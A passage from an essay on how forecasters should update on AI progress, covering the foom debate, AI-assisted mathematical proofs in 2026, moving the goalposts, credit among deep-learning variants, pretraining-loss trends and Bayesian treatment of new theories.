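AlphaGo Zero was harder to classify, because the same kind of neural network was already useful for recognising images and playing video games. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether a single AI system could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from a great many specialised parts and accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky expected more from simple, general designs. In October 2017 Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo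 Zero and the Foom Debate*, called the new program "an element of evidence" for his side. His case had four premises:

1. On Hanson's view, a system needs a large stock of human knowledge to do well in a field. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go theory and played better than the versions that had studied human games.
2. On Hanson's view, no single laboratory should get far ahead, because strong systems need components from many companies. DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero around one network, from ideas that were already public, and its design was simpler than its predecessors'.
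3. On Hanson's view, ability should grow slowly. Computer Go went from programs that could not seriously challenge a professional to programs far beyond any human in about two years, and AlphaGo Zero needed only three days of play to become superhuman.
4. AlphaGo Zero is not general. But if progress is going to be slow and piecemeal even after AI becomes general, it should already have looked slow and piecemeal in 2017.

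Hanson disputed the relevance of the evidence more than the facts. He replied that the disagreement was about systems whose abilities are as broad as the whole economy. Computer scientists have always found simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He had never claimed that they had found the last one, and he expected more. But he doubted that simple tools would be enough, since most useful software combines them in complicated ways. So he thought one capable system that mainly uses one simple tool was little evidence either way. He compared this to terrorism, where a large attack is technically evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but every quiet day before it was evidence that they weren't, and the whole record may favor neither conclusion.

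Hanson was right that finding a new tool can't count against a view on which people keep finding them. But Yudkowsky's evidence also included the fact that the new version of AlphaGo was both simpler and stronger than the old one, which is somewhat surprising if strength comes from accumulated detail. When a reader raised this, Hanson answered that he was counting it as the difference between N tools and N + 1.

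The exchange therefore depended on the assumption that mastering Go resembles mastering the things people do for a living. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed features of Go that suit a learning program. The rules are exact, nothing is hidden or random, a program can list every legal move, and it is always clear who has won. He thought the method should transfer to chess with hardly any changes. Another reader doubted it, because chess rewards fast search with a crude count of the pieces. Within two months, DeepMind reported that a version of the program had trained for a day and then beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. The doubter conceded that this was impressive, but estimated that DeepMind's program had used several thousand times as much computing power as Stockfish. Chess has all of the features on Mowshowitz's list, so the result couldn't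 show whether the method would work without them.

Hanson and Yudkowsky each gave some idea of what would count against their views. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he would be influenced by examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance, and in particular by evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important design feature. He would also track the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of progress. He thinks the best evidence of how much complexity a broad system needs is the complexity of actual broad systems. Yudkowsky's premises imply that a Go program would have counted against him if it had needed hand-built features, human games and parts from many firms, and had improved slowly. But he set out those premises only after seeing the result, and he relied on his memory of Hanson's views.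 He also admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

Yudkowsky's most useful step was to write down a defence that Hanson's side might now offer, that the world outside Go is full of facts that take a long time to learn, however fast a machine thinks. He proposed recording that as an assumption and watching for evidence against it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who reread the essay after the release of GPT-3, thought that much of it applied to language models, since one simple design had overtaken many specialised systems. Language is also a far more open field than Go, so GPT-3 was better evidence for the second premise than any board game could be, though it was worse evidence for the first because it got its abilities from an enormous amount of human writing.

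### The proofs of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to attempt the problem. Claude failed, but it raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. By October an AI had proved that none of the zeros is more than a fixed distance from the line.

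On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

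Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. This means that no reasonably small sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic showed the number of operations for an n-by-n grid must grow at least as fast as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), and OpenAI proved the slightly weaker exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial in n but more slowly than an exponential.

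Yudkowsky thought the Riemann proof should change minds more than the proofs before it. In a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he argued that until then one could fairly ask whether the famous problems AI had solved just happened to be easy for AI. The Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it for decades as the warning sign to watch for. Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) reports that few people expected the proof so soon, and that it hugely surprised even those who had followed the year's earlier results.

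Gary Marcus gives more of the credit to Alpöge. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that an exceptional mathematician guided the model for months. Marcus argues that if AGI had arrived, the work would not have needed Alpöge. The person's contribution is therefore a third unknown, along with the power of the method and the difficulty of the task.

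The hundreds of results that OpenAI had released on 6 October help with that question. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), citing Quanta Magazine's coverage, notes that most of them came from a single prompt, whereas an expert helped throughout the Riemann proof. The October results are therefore better evidence of what the model can do alone. But OpenAI published the problems on which its model had made progress, so those problems may have been easier than they looked. Nobody chose the Riemann Hypothesis after seeing which problems a model could solve. Together, the two cases make it hard to maintain that AI succeeds in mathematics only where an expert steers it or where the problem was easier than it looked.

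### Problems with answers that a machine can check

Even so, all of these results come from a field where checking an answer is far easier than finding one. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of correctly proving an intermediate step on each independent attempt. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%, and a proof checker will identify it. Without a checker, the user would have about five correct proofs on average among the 500 but no easy way to find them, so the same model would seem nearly useless.

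Being able to check answers doesn't by itself make a problem easy. Mathematicians had proof checkers for decades before 2026, and nobody could have proved the Riemann hypothesis by generating proofs at random. The model has to propose steps good enough that a feasible number of attempts will include a right one. So the sensible alternative to "the method is general" is now "the method is general wherever someone can test the answers easily", rather than "the method is narrow".

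Suppose the forecaster starts with 50% credence that a method is narrow, 30% that it is general for checkable tasks only, and 20% that it is general without restriction. She gives the proofs a 2% chance on the first hypothesis and 30% on each of the others. After the proofs appear, her credences become 6%, 56% and 38%. Her credence in unrestricted generality has nearly doubled, but the odds between the last two hypotheses are still 3 to 2, because the proofs were equally likely under both. For the same reason, ten more theorems would not change those odds.

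To separate these two explanations, a researcher needs results on work that no program can grade. The First Proof challenge held its second round in June 2026 and paid experts to grade the answers. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got six or seven of the ten problems essentially right. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five. The best system was built on the same ChatGPT model but could consult a "council" of other models when it got stuck. The entrants also produced a lot of rubbish, left out citations, and in some cases ran up nearly $1,000 in charges to reach a wrong answer. Better models overtook them within months, so the scores are out of date. But they show one model doing better once its builders gave it more criticism, though the council may also have supplied ideas.

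The October papers included a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, tried to read OpenAI's paper on the night it came out. Lean had certified the proof, but she found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant, according to her messages, which Aaronson (2026) reprints in *The Mathocalypse*. Alpöge didn't publish a readable version of his proof. He first said it was over 250,000 pages long, then said that this was a joke and that the true figure was 60,000, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein used three AI systems to draft a guide in ordinary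 mathematical language. Two days after the announcement, it was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen unproved statements (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

So the models did very well on work that a checker could mark and poorly at explaining it to people. We would expect this if their ability were general only for checkable tasks, but it is fairly weak evidence for that. Companies may have put less effort into clear exposition, and two days is very little time to explain a proof of that size. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by mid-October mathematicians had already made sense of that month's proof about the zeros.

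Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that one can definitely test, including improving AI itself. If he is right, a method that works only on checkable tasks could still speed up the search for one without that restriction, so the restriction might be less reassuring than it sounds.

### When does reinterpreting a test become moving the goalposts?

Moving the goalposts means changing what a test would prove after seeing the result, in order to protect a belief. Critics of AI are accused of this whenever they respond to a machine's success by saying the task was easier than it looked. The accusation is sometimes unfair, as the example with two unknowns shows. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster had to lower her credence that the task needs generality from 60% to 33%, so refusing to reconsider the task would have been a mistake.

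A researcher should not choose her starting probability after seeing the result. If she was 90% sure that the task needs generality, she has to accept a 76% probability that the method is powerful. If she stops at 50% and explains that the task was always a doubtful test, she is reasoning as if she had started at 60%, which she hadn't. How far she revises should therefore depend on what she said before the result. She should revise a lot if she had called the task a good test of generality, and only a little if she had called it a poor one.

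The same rule applies to failures. In the first version of the example, a failure would have lowered her credence in the method from 30% to 21% and raised her credence that the task needs generality from 60% to 71%. A critic who calls a task easy when a machine succeeds should have been ready to think it harder if the machine had failed. Davis fell short of this in 1996, when he wrote that Kasparov's victory proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" about the power of abstraction, and then that the essential point would stand even if a later program won. He at least said so in advance, but Kasparov's victory could not have proved the claim if a defeat would not have weakened it.

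Researchers who said nothing about a test beforehand can also honestly change their minds about it if they learn something about the task that other people can verify. Anyone could see that Deep Blue only chose chess moves, so its wins showed that winning at chess did not require conversation or general knowledge.

Hofstadter revised his view of chess well. He had published his expectation, openly admitted that he had been wrong, and correctly identified the belief that had misled him. His reasoning about music and literature is less convincing. In 1979 he had grouped chess with them as a creative pursuit. In 1996 he took chess out of the group but left the other two in, because they involve emotion and mortality and, he said, require a soul. If he had thought all three needed general intelligence for much the same reason, learning that the reason was wrong for chess should have made him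 less sure about music. He did commit himself in advance, saying that he would find it terrible if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level. Many years later, he changed his mind about much more than chess.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight, so Alpöge's code doesn't qualify as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The article's introduction describes this definition as radical and new, and they proposed it after the result. The concern behind it is older, since mathematicians complained in the 1970s that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem taught them too little. So it is fair to say that the code lacks something mathematicians have long wanted. But inferring that the model achieved less than people thought would mean changing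 the standard after the result, because before November the open question was whether the hypothesis is true, and the model helped to settle it.

Marcus objected that an AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. This objection can be tested, because it implies that he should revise his view if an AI proves something of comparable difficulty without guidance.

Enthusiasts can change the standard too, by deciding after a success that the task had been the decisive test all along. Yudkowsky's claim that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance is the right sort of defence against that charge, but he doesn't say in his statement who they were or what they thought a proof would show. Someone who wrote in 2010 that a machine able to prove it could do any intellectual work has to revise their views a great deal, but merely calling it the hardest problem in mathematics made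 no prediction about the rest of intelligence.

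## Which part of an approach earns the credit?

GPT-3 is a neural network and, more narrowly, a deep-learning system, a transformer, a language model and the product of one company's training recipe. Each category contains the next, so a success for GPT-3 is a success for all of them. Astral Codex Ten describes such categories as an evolutionary tree that starts with the neural networks of the 1950s and branches at modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and models that reason at length before answering (2024). Most people who argue about language models expect AGI to share an ancestor with these models, but they disagree about how far back that ancestor is.

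### How evidence about a variant reaches the paradigm

Nobody can test a whole paradigm directly, because "deep learning" by itself doesn't predict the result of any experiment. Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, use a hierarchical Bayesian model to explain how evidence can still count for or against one. A paradigm at the top level makes some specific theories more probable than others, and each specific theory makes some observations more probable than others. The two levels combine like this:

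**P(E | paradigm) = the sum, over its variants, of P(variant | paradigm) × P(E | variant)**

The probability that a paradigm gives to the evidence is an average over its variants, weighted by how probable each variant was beforehand. A paradigm with one variant that predicted a success and a dozen that didn't gets only modest credit. Henderson and colleagues show the same effect with curves. The best quadratic curve always fits a set of points at least as well as the best straight line, but most quadratics fit badly. With only a few points, the family of straight lines usually gives the data a higher probability, and the family of quadratics overtakes it only if enough further data follow a curve.

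The paradigm also affects what to expect of specific theories. In one case from the paper, a computer learner has to work out the causal links among 16 conditions, some diseases and some symptoms. After 20 examples, the learner put most of its probability on the right general pattern, in which diseases cause symptoms, although it could not yet identify any particular link. This was possible because weak clues about many different links can all support the same pattern. After a few more examples, it used the pattern to identify the individual links almost perfectly. A learner with no general pattern wrongly inferred links, such as a symptom causing a disease.

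In the same way, a researcher could become confident in deep learning through many scattered successes without knowing which kind of network matters most. She could then reasonably expect more from an untried network than she would have before those successes.

### A success that leaves one variant where it was

A forecaster might have four hypotheses about the route to AGI. Under three of them, deep learning is enough, each through a different kind of system, and under the fourth it isn't. A language model then does something she had thought unlikely. In the table, world models are networks that learn from observation how their surroundings behave.

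| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of the success | Credence before × chance | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning suffices, through language models | 10% | 40% | 4% | 40% |
| Deep learning suffices, through world models | 20% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Deep learning suffices, through trial and error | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Deep learning does not suffice | 60% | 5% | 3% | 30% |

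The products add up to 10%, the overall chance she gave the success. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. Deep learning as a whole rises from 40% to 70%. The formula for paradigms gives the same result. The success had a probability of 0.25 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.25 × 10% = 17.5% under deep learning, which is 3.5 times the 5% under the rival.

World models stay at 20%, because the success was exactly as likely under that hypothesis as she thought it was overall. A hypothesis becomes more probable only if the success was more likely under it than her overall estimate. The success still matters to someone who favours world models, because world models were twice as probable as language models before it and are now half as probable.

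An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake by giving deep learning as a whole the 40% that belongs to language models. That would put deep learning at 84% instead of 70%, as if nobody had taken its other variants seriously.

If language models later turn out to be a dead end, the forecaster has to drop the top row, which leaves deep learning at 50%. Without the success, dropping that row would have left it at 33%. Deep learning keeps some of the credit because its other variants also made the success more probable than the rival did.

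### Who doubts language models, and who doubts deep learning?

The four rows roughly match positions that researchers hold. Yann LeCun, for example, favours world models. He said in a podcast interview in March 2025 that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, and later that year he announced he was leaving Meta to start a company built on world models. In January 2022 he had predicted that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that pushing a table also moves the object on top of it, but chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. LeCun kept his general view, which is consistent with the failed prediction, but the failure counts against his argument that such facts are missing from text.

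Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, favours learning by trial and error. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which supporters of scaling often quote, he argued that general methods that use growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. But on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, Sutton said that language models imitate people, have no goal in the world and don't learn from the consequences of what they do. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of his lesson. He still believes in both the lesson and the value of experience, but disagrees with other enthusiasts for computation about what a system should learn from.

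François Chollet, who doubts that larger models alone will produce intelligence, has openly revised his views. In a talk in June 2025, he said that making base models about 50,000 times larger had raised their scores on his original ARC puzzles only from 0% to about 10%. Letting a system adapt to each new puzzle while it worked raised scores much further. OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason, had reached 75.7% in December 2024, and Chollet called it a real breakthrough. In 2025 he said he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to five. He treated o3's success as strong evidence for this kind of adaptation, but not for scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

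Gary Marcus doubts that deep learning is enough without symbolic methods. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he put the probability that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90% and that it needs symbol manipulation at 80%. Scott Alexander, arguing the other side, had said 60% and 34%. Both thought a shift more likely than not, and they disagreed more about what it would be. Marcus allowed that he could be right about needing a shift and wrong about its nature. He also promised to admit his error in a video if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could follow whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters. In July 2025, he argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated his position, because they did better when they could run computer code.

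Defenders of scaling credit pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the other techniques now in use mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, takes a broader view. He said in a February 2026 interview that the version of the scaling hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 already included scaling both prediction and reinforcement learning. If so, the success of reasoning models counts fully in his favour. Anyone who expected prediction alone to suffice has to give up that belief, even if they still expect large networks to reach AGI.

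An Astral Codex Ten essay defends extrapolating from the progress of language models even if they fail to reach AGI. In the past, new paradigms took over when old ones stopped turning extra computation into better results, so a successor would probably continue from where language models stopped and at the same rate. This may be a good way to forecast dates, but it can't show which part of a method deserves credit, because the forecast would be roughly the same whichever part it was.

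### Whose prediction does a hybrid system bear out?

Most of today's leading systems combine several of these ideas. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* Marcus imagined a first AGI that was half language model and half symbolic system. Supporters of language models would be tempted to declare victory because the system descended from GPT-3, while he would claim a "moral victory" because it combined the two approaches. He also complained that a bet on "deep learning based" AI excludes very little, since the phrase might cover a system in which deep learning was one mechanism among a dozen.

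AlphaProof, one of the two Google DeepMind systems that reached the silver standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, combined a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning and wrote its proofs in Lean. Marcus counted it as a success for hybrids with symbolic parts. Sutton and David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, cited it in 2025 as a success for learning from experience, because it had started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more. A defender of scaling could point to the language model. All of them had some claim to the credit, since each had favoured an ingredient that the system used.

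Asking what each part did helps researchers assign credit. A proof checker that runs only on the finished answer makes readers more confident but adds nothing to the model's ability. If the model can run the checker while it works and correct its mistakes, the two form a hybrid in Marcus's sense. If the checker provides rewards during training, as it did for AlphaProof, some of its influence remains in the network even after the developers remove the checker.

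The best evidence comes from removing a part and seeing what still works. The models that won Olympiad gold in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so a formal checker was not necessary at the contest, though it had seemed important a year earlier. That counts against the claim that a model needs a symbolic component while solving problems at this level. It is weaker evidence against Marcus's broader claim, because the companies did not fully disclose how they trained the models, and reliable reasoning outside mathematics might still require symbols.

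Credit for the success of reinforcement learning is harder to assign. In 2020, GPT-3's developers expected that scaling pure prediction would hit limits and suggested adding reinforcement learning, so its later success supports their view as well as Sutton's. It supports Sutton's view only in part, because he wanted agents to learn from their own experience of the world from the start, whereas reasoning models first learn from human text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

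Anthropic published figures in December 2026 that allow a rough comparison. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, lists several models' pretraining loss beside their scores on an index of overall capability. Pretraining loss measures errors in predicting text, so lower is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Trained to reason at length? | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | No | 127 |
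| o3 | about 0.902 | Yes | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | No | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 got 10 points more than GPT-4o from better pretraining. If the two improvements simply added up, a model with both would score 159. If it scored 170 instead, the extra 11 points would belong to the combination, and there would be no correct way to divide them. Someone who added pretraining first would credit them to reinforcement learning, and someone who added reinforcement learning first would credit them to pretraining. Pachocki's claim that other methods harness what pretraining builds suggests a large joint effect of this kind. These three models can't test it, because none of them has both improvements.

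A comparison across more models also supports giving substantial credit to work outside pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among those with equally good pretraining, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of all these public models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov doesn't know whether the figure holds for the leading companies' private models.

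The timing of progress can also help identify its cause, though people interpret it differently. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models sped up later, in late 2025, and some observers credit AI agents that help with research. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger offers a simpler explanation. The 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's, and each company roughly doubled its pace once, so Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later. If so, counting it as separate evidence for AI-assisted research would credit the wrong cause.

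### What the pretraining-loss figures can show

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published a record of pretraining loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He measured loss as log-perplexity on text the models hadn't seen. Raschka explains that this is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word). Reversing the logarithm turns the average into a typical probability for the correct token. The loss figures here, apart from GPT-4.5's, come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

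| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The small steps add up over a long text. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a 100-token passage about three million (e^15) times as probable.

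In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and under five months at the later one.

This is good evidence against the claim that pretraining had stopped improving. Someone who believed that in 2025 should have thought such a fall unlikely, and Raschka, who had long said that pretraining was merely boring, can take some credit. But people had a reason to believe the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss despite being almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from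 later training and reasoning. Anyone who said in 2025 that larger pretraining runs were disappointing was right about the results up to then, but wrong if they concluded that the method was exhausted.

The same figures are much weaker evidence on whether scale caused the improvement. OpenAI plotted loss against the date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against the computation used in training. Under standard scaling laws, each further cut in loss takes a larger multiple of computation than the last, so a sudden acceleration suggests either a very large increase in computation or something else. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, favours a mixture, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied the research it had saved up and used the computing power it had accumulated. If so, the steep part of the curve partly reflects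 catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake.

Evidence from outside OpenAI also points to improvements other than scale. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than people tend to assume. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than McCandlish's figure, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

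Whether such improvements favour the scaling hypothesis depends on which changes count as fundamentally new ideas. Better filtering of training data hardly counts as one, so a supporter can accept that it helps and still hold the hypothesis. The same improvements are also what one would expect on the weaker view that Gwern attributed to DeepMind, in which scale matters but researchers must keep inventing and tuning components. The loss figures don't distinguish between the two views.

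The measurement has weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models on its own unpublished code, and Mowshowitz reports worries that a change in how models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. He also reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own record, which also shows loss falling over time. That makes the fall at OpenAI more likely to be real, but it isn't evidence that the sudden steepening is real. Each company uses its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Kaplan finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

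Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether scaling is enough for AGI. LeCun's doubts are about the physical world and Sutton's are about learning from experience, and both would expect a bigger language model to predict code better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges that the lowest achievable loss is unknown and that loss is detached from tests of what a model can do. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a start on such a prediction, but to make it a test of the scaling hypothesis, he would have to name the abilities before a model reaches that range, and his critics would have to say how likely they think those abilities are.

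## What if no one had thought of the explanation beforehand?

In 2009 the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson told Eliezer Yudkowsky that, for all he knew, human-level AI was thousands of years away. When a reader later asked whether that had been a reasonable view, Aaronson (2022) replied in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had known of the thesis that human-level AI would appear once computers matched the brain's computing power, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He had thought it one of the stupidest he had ever heard, because researchers would still have to work out what to do with the computation, and that might take centuries. By 2022 he thought the thesis contained more truth than almost anyone had imagined in 2000, although new ideas such as the transformer had helped and nobody knew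 whether it would hold all the way to AGI.

Aaronson hadn't foreseen how much scaling alone would achieve, and he said hardly any experts had either. Even Yudkowsky told him over dinner that he hadn't expected it. Aaronson still didn't know what argument should have persuaded him in 2009.

In a later post, *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson recalls thinking in 2014 that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying it, and assumed they had a good reason. A comment under the post, signed by the learning theorist Misha Belkin, suggests one possible reason. In 2010 theorists thought they understood machine learning fairly well, and their theory implied that such progress was impossible with any method in sight.

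Aaronson had heard Kurzweil's thesis and given it almost no credence. Bayes' rule can correct that mistake, though it takes a lot of evidence. Going from 0.1% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. But most people had never considered the more specific hypothesis that a network trained to predict internet text would learn to converse and write programs, so they had no prior to update.

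Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a hypothesis one had not thought of before, and they call the difficulty this creates for Bayesians "the problem of new theories." Aronowitz's *The Problem of New Theories* gives the example of a woman who finds pears in her fridge and raises her credence that her roommate went shopping from 50% to about 80%. She then notices that the pears have leaves and no stickers, and realizes that her friend Nina, who grows pears, may have visited. Bayes' rule rules out possibilities already under consideration and redistributes their probability among the rest, so it could not have introduced the possibility that Nina visited.

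Researchers can partly solve this problem by including a catch-all hypothesis from the start, the hypothesis that the true explanation is one they haven't listed.

### Making room for a new theory

*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) describes and tests a rule for using the catch-all that the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed in 2016. A new theory takes its prior from the catch-all, and the catch-all keeps the rest. The old theories keep the same odds relative to one another. The forecaster then applies Bayes' rule as if the new theory had been on her list before the evidence came in.

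Suppose a researcher has 50% credence in theory A, 30% in theory B and 20% in a catch-all for theories she hasn't thought of. An AI system does something that had a 5% chance under each of the three. She is surprised, but her credences don't change because the result was equally likely under all of them. Then she thinks of a new theory, N, under which the result had a 50% chance, and decides that N should have had 5 of the catch-all's 20 percentage points.

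| Hypothesis | Credence before the result | Chance of the result | Credence × chance | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 34.5% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 20.7% |
| N | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 34.5% |
| Something else | 15% | 5% | 0.75% | 10.3% |

N started with a tenth of A's credence, but the result was ten times as probable under N as under A, so they now have equal credence. The odds of A to B are still 5 to 3.

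The answer depends heavily on the 5%, which she chose after she had seen the result.

| Share given to N | N after | A after | B after | Something else after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 46% | 28% | 17% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 34.5% | 20.7% | 10.3% |
| 10% | 53% | 26% | 16% | 5% |
| 20% | 71% | 18% | 11% | 0% |

A researcher may give a new theory, N, a generous prior probability because it explains the surprise neatly. If she raises the prior from 5% to 15% for that reason, N ends at 64% after she updates on the result, and she has counted the result twice. She can choose a better prior by describing N to a colleague who hasn't heard the news and asking how likely it sounds. Such a colleague is harder to find when the news is as widely known as GPT-3.

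The catch-all's 20% at least limits N, which can't take more than all of it and so can't end above 71%. Wenmackers and Romeijn give up that limit because they think nobody can sensibly put a number on the catch-all. They leave its probability indefinite and calculate only how the listed theories compare. On their version, the forecaster can conclude that N and A are equally probable and each five-thirds as probable as B, but she can't give any of them a percentage unless she assumes that one of her listed theories is true. Sterkenburg and de Heide find it unclear what an indefinite probability means, or whether it limits a new theory's probability at all.

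### Can anyone put a number on "something else"?

The usual argument against giving the catch-all hypothesis a probability is that nobody knows what it contains. If we don't know what a hypothesis claims, we can't judge how well it fits the evidence.

Against this, de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, imagines someone given a wrapped book who thinks it might be a novel or poetry and has never heard of short stories. If the giver loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the most probable answer, even though the person can't describe what that would be. Physicists who know how many theories their predecessors abandoned can likewise be fairly confident that the right theory is one nobody has formulated. De Canson also notes that ordinary hypotheses can be just as obscure. A layperson told that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum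 gravity understands neither any better than "something else", but nobody concludes that those two can't have probabilities.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that no number can be given. A forecaster could estimate one for AI by counting how often the accepted explanation of a past success was on anybody's list beforehand. But she also needs to estimate how likely the new result is if the true explanation is unlisted, and that estimate matters a great deal. In the example it was 5%, the same as for A and B, so the result left the catch-all at 20% before she thought of N. She might instead have reasoned that a result that looks odd on every listed theory is less odd if the list is missing something. If she had put the chance at 20%, the catch-all would have risen to 50% before she thought of any new theory, which would have given her a good reason to start looking for one.

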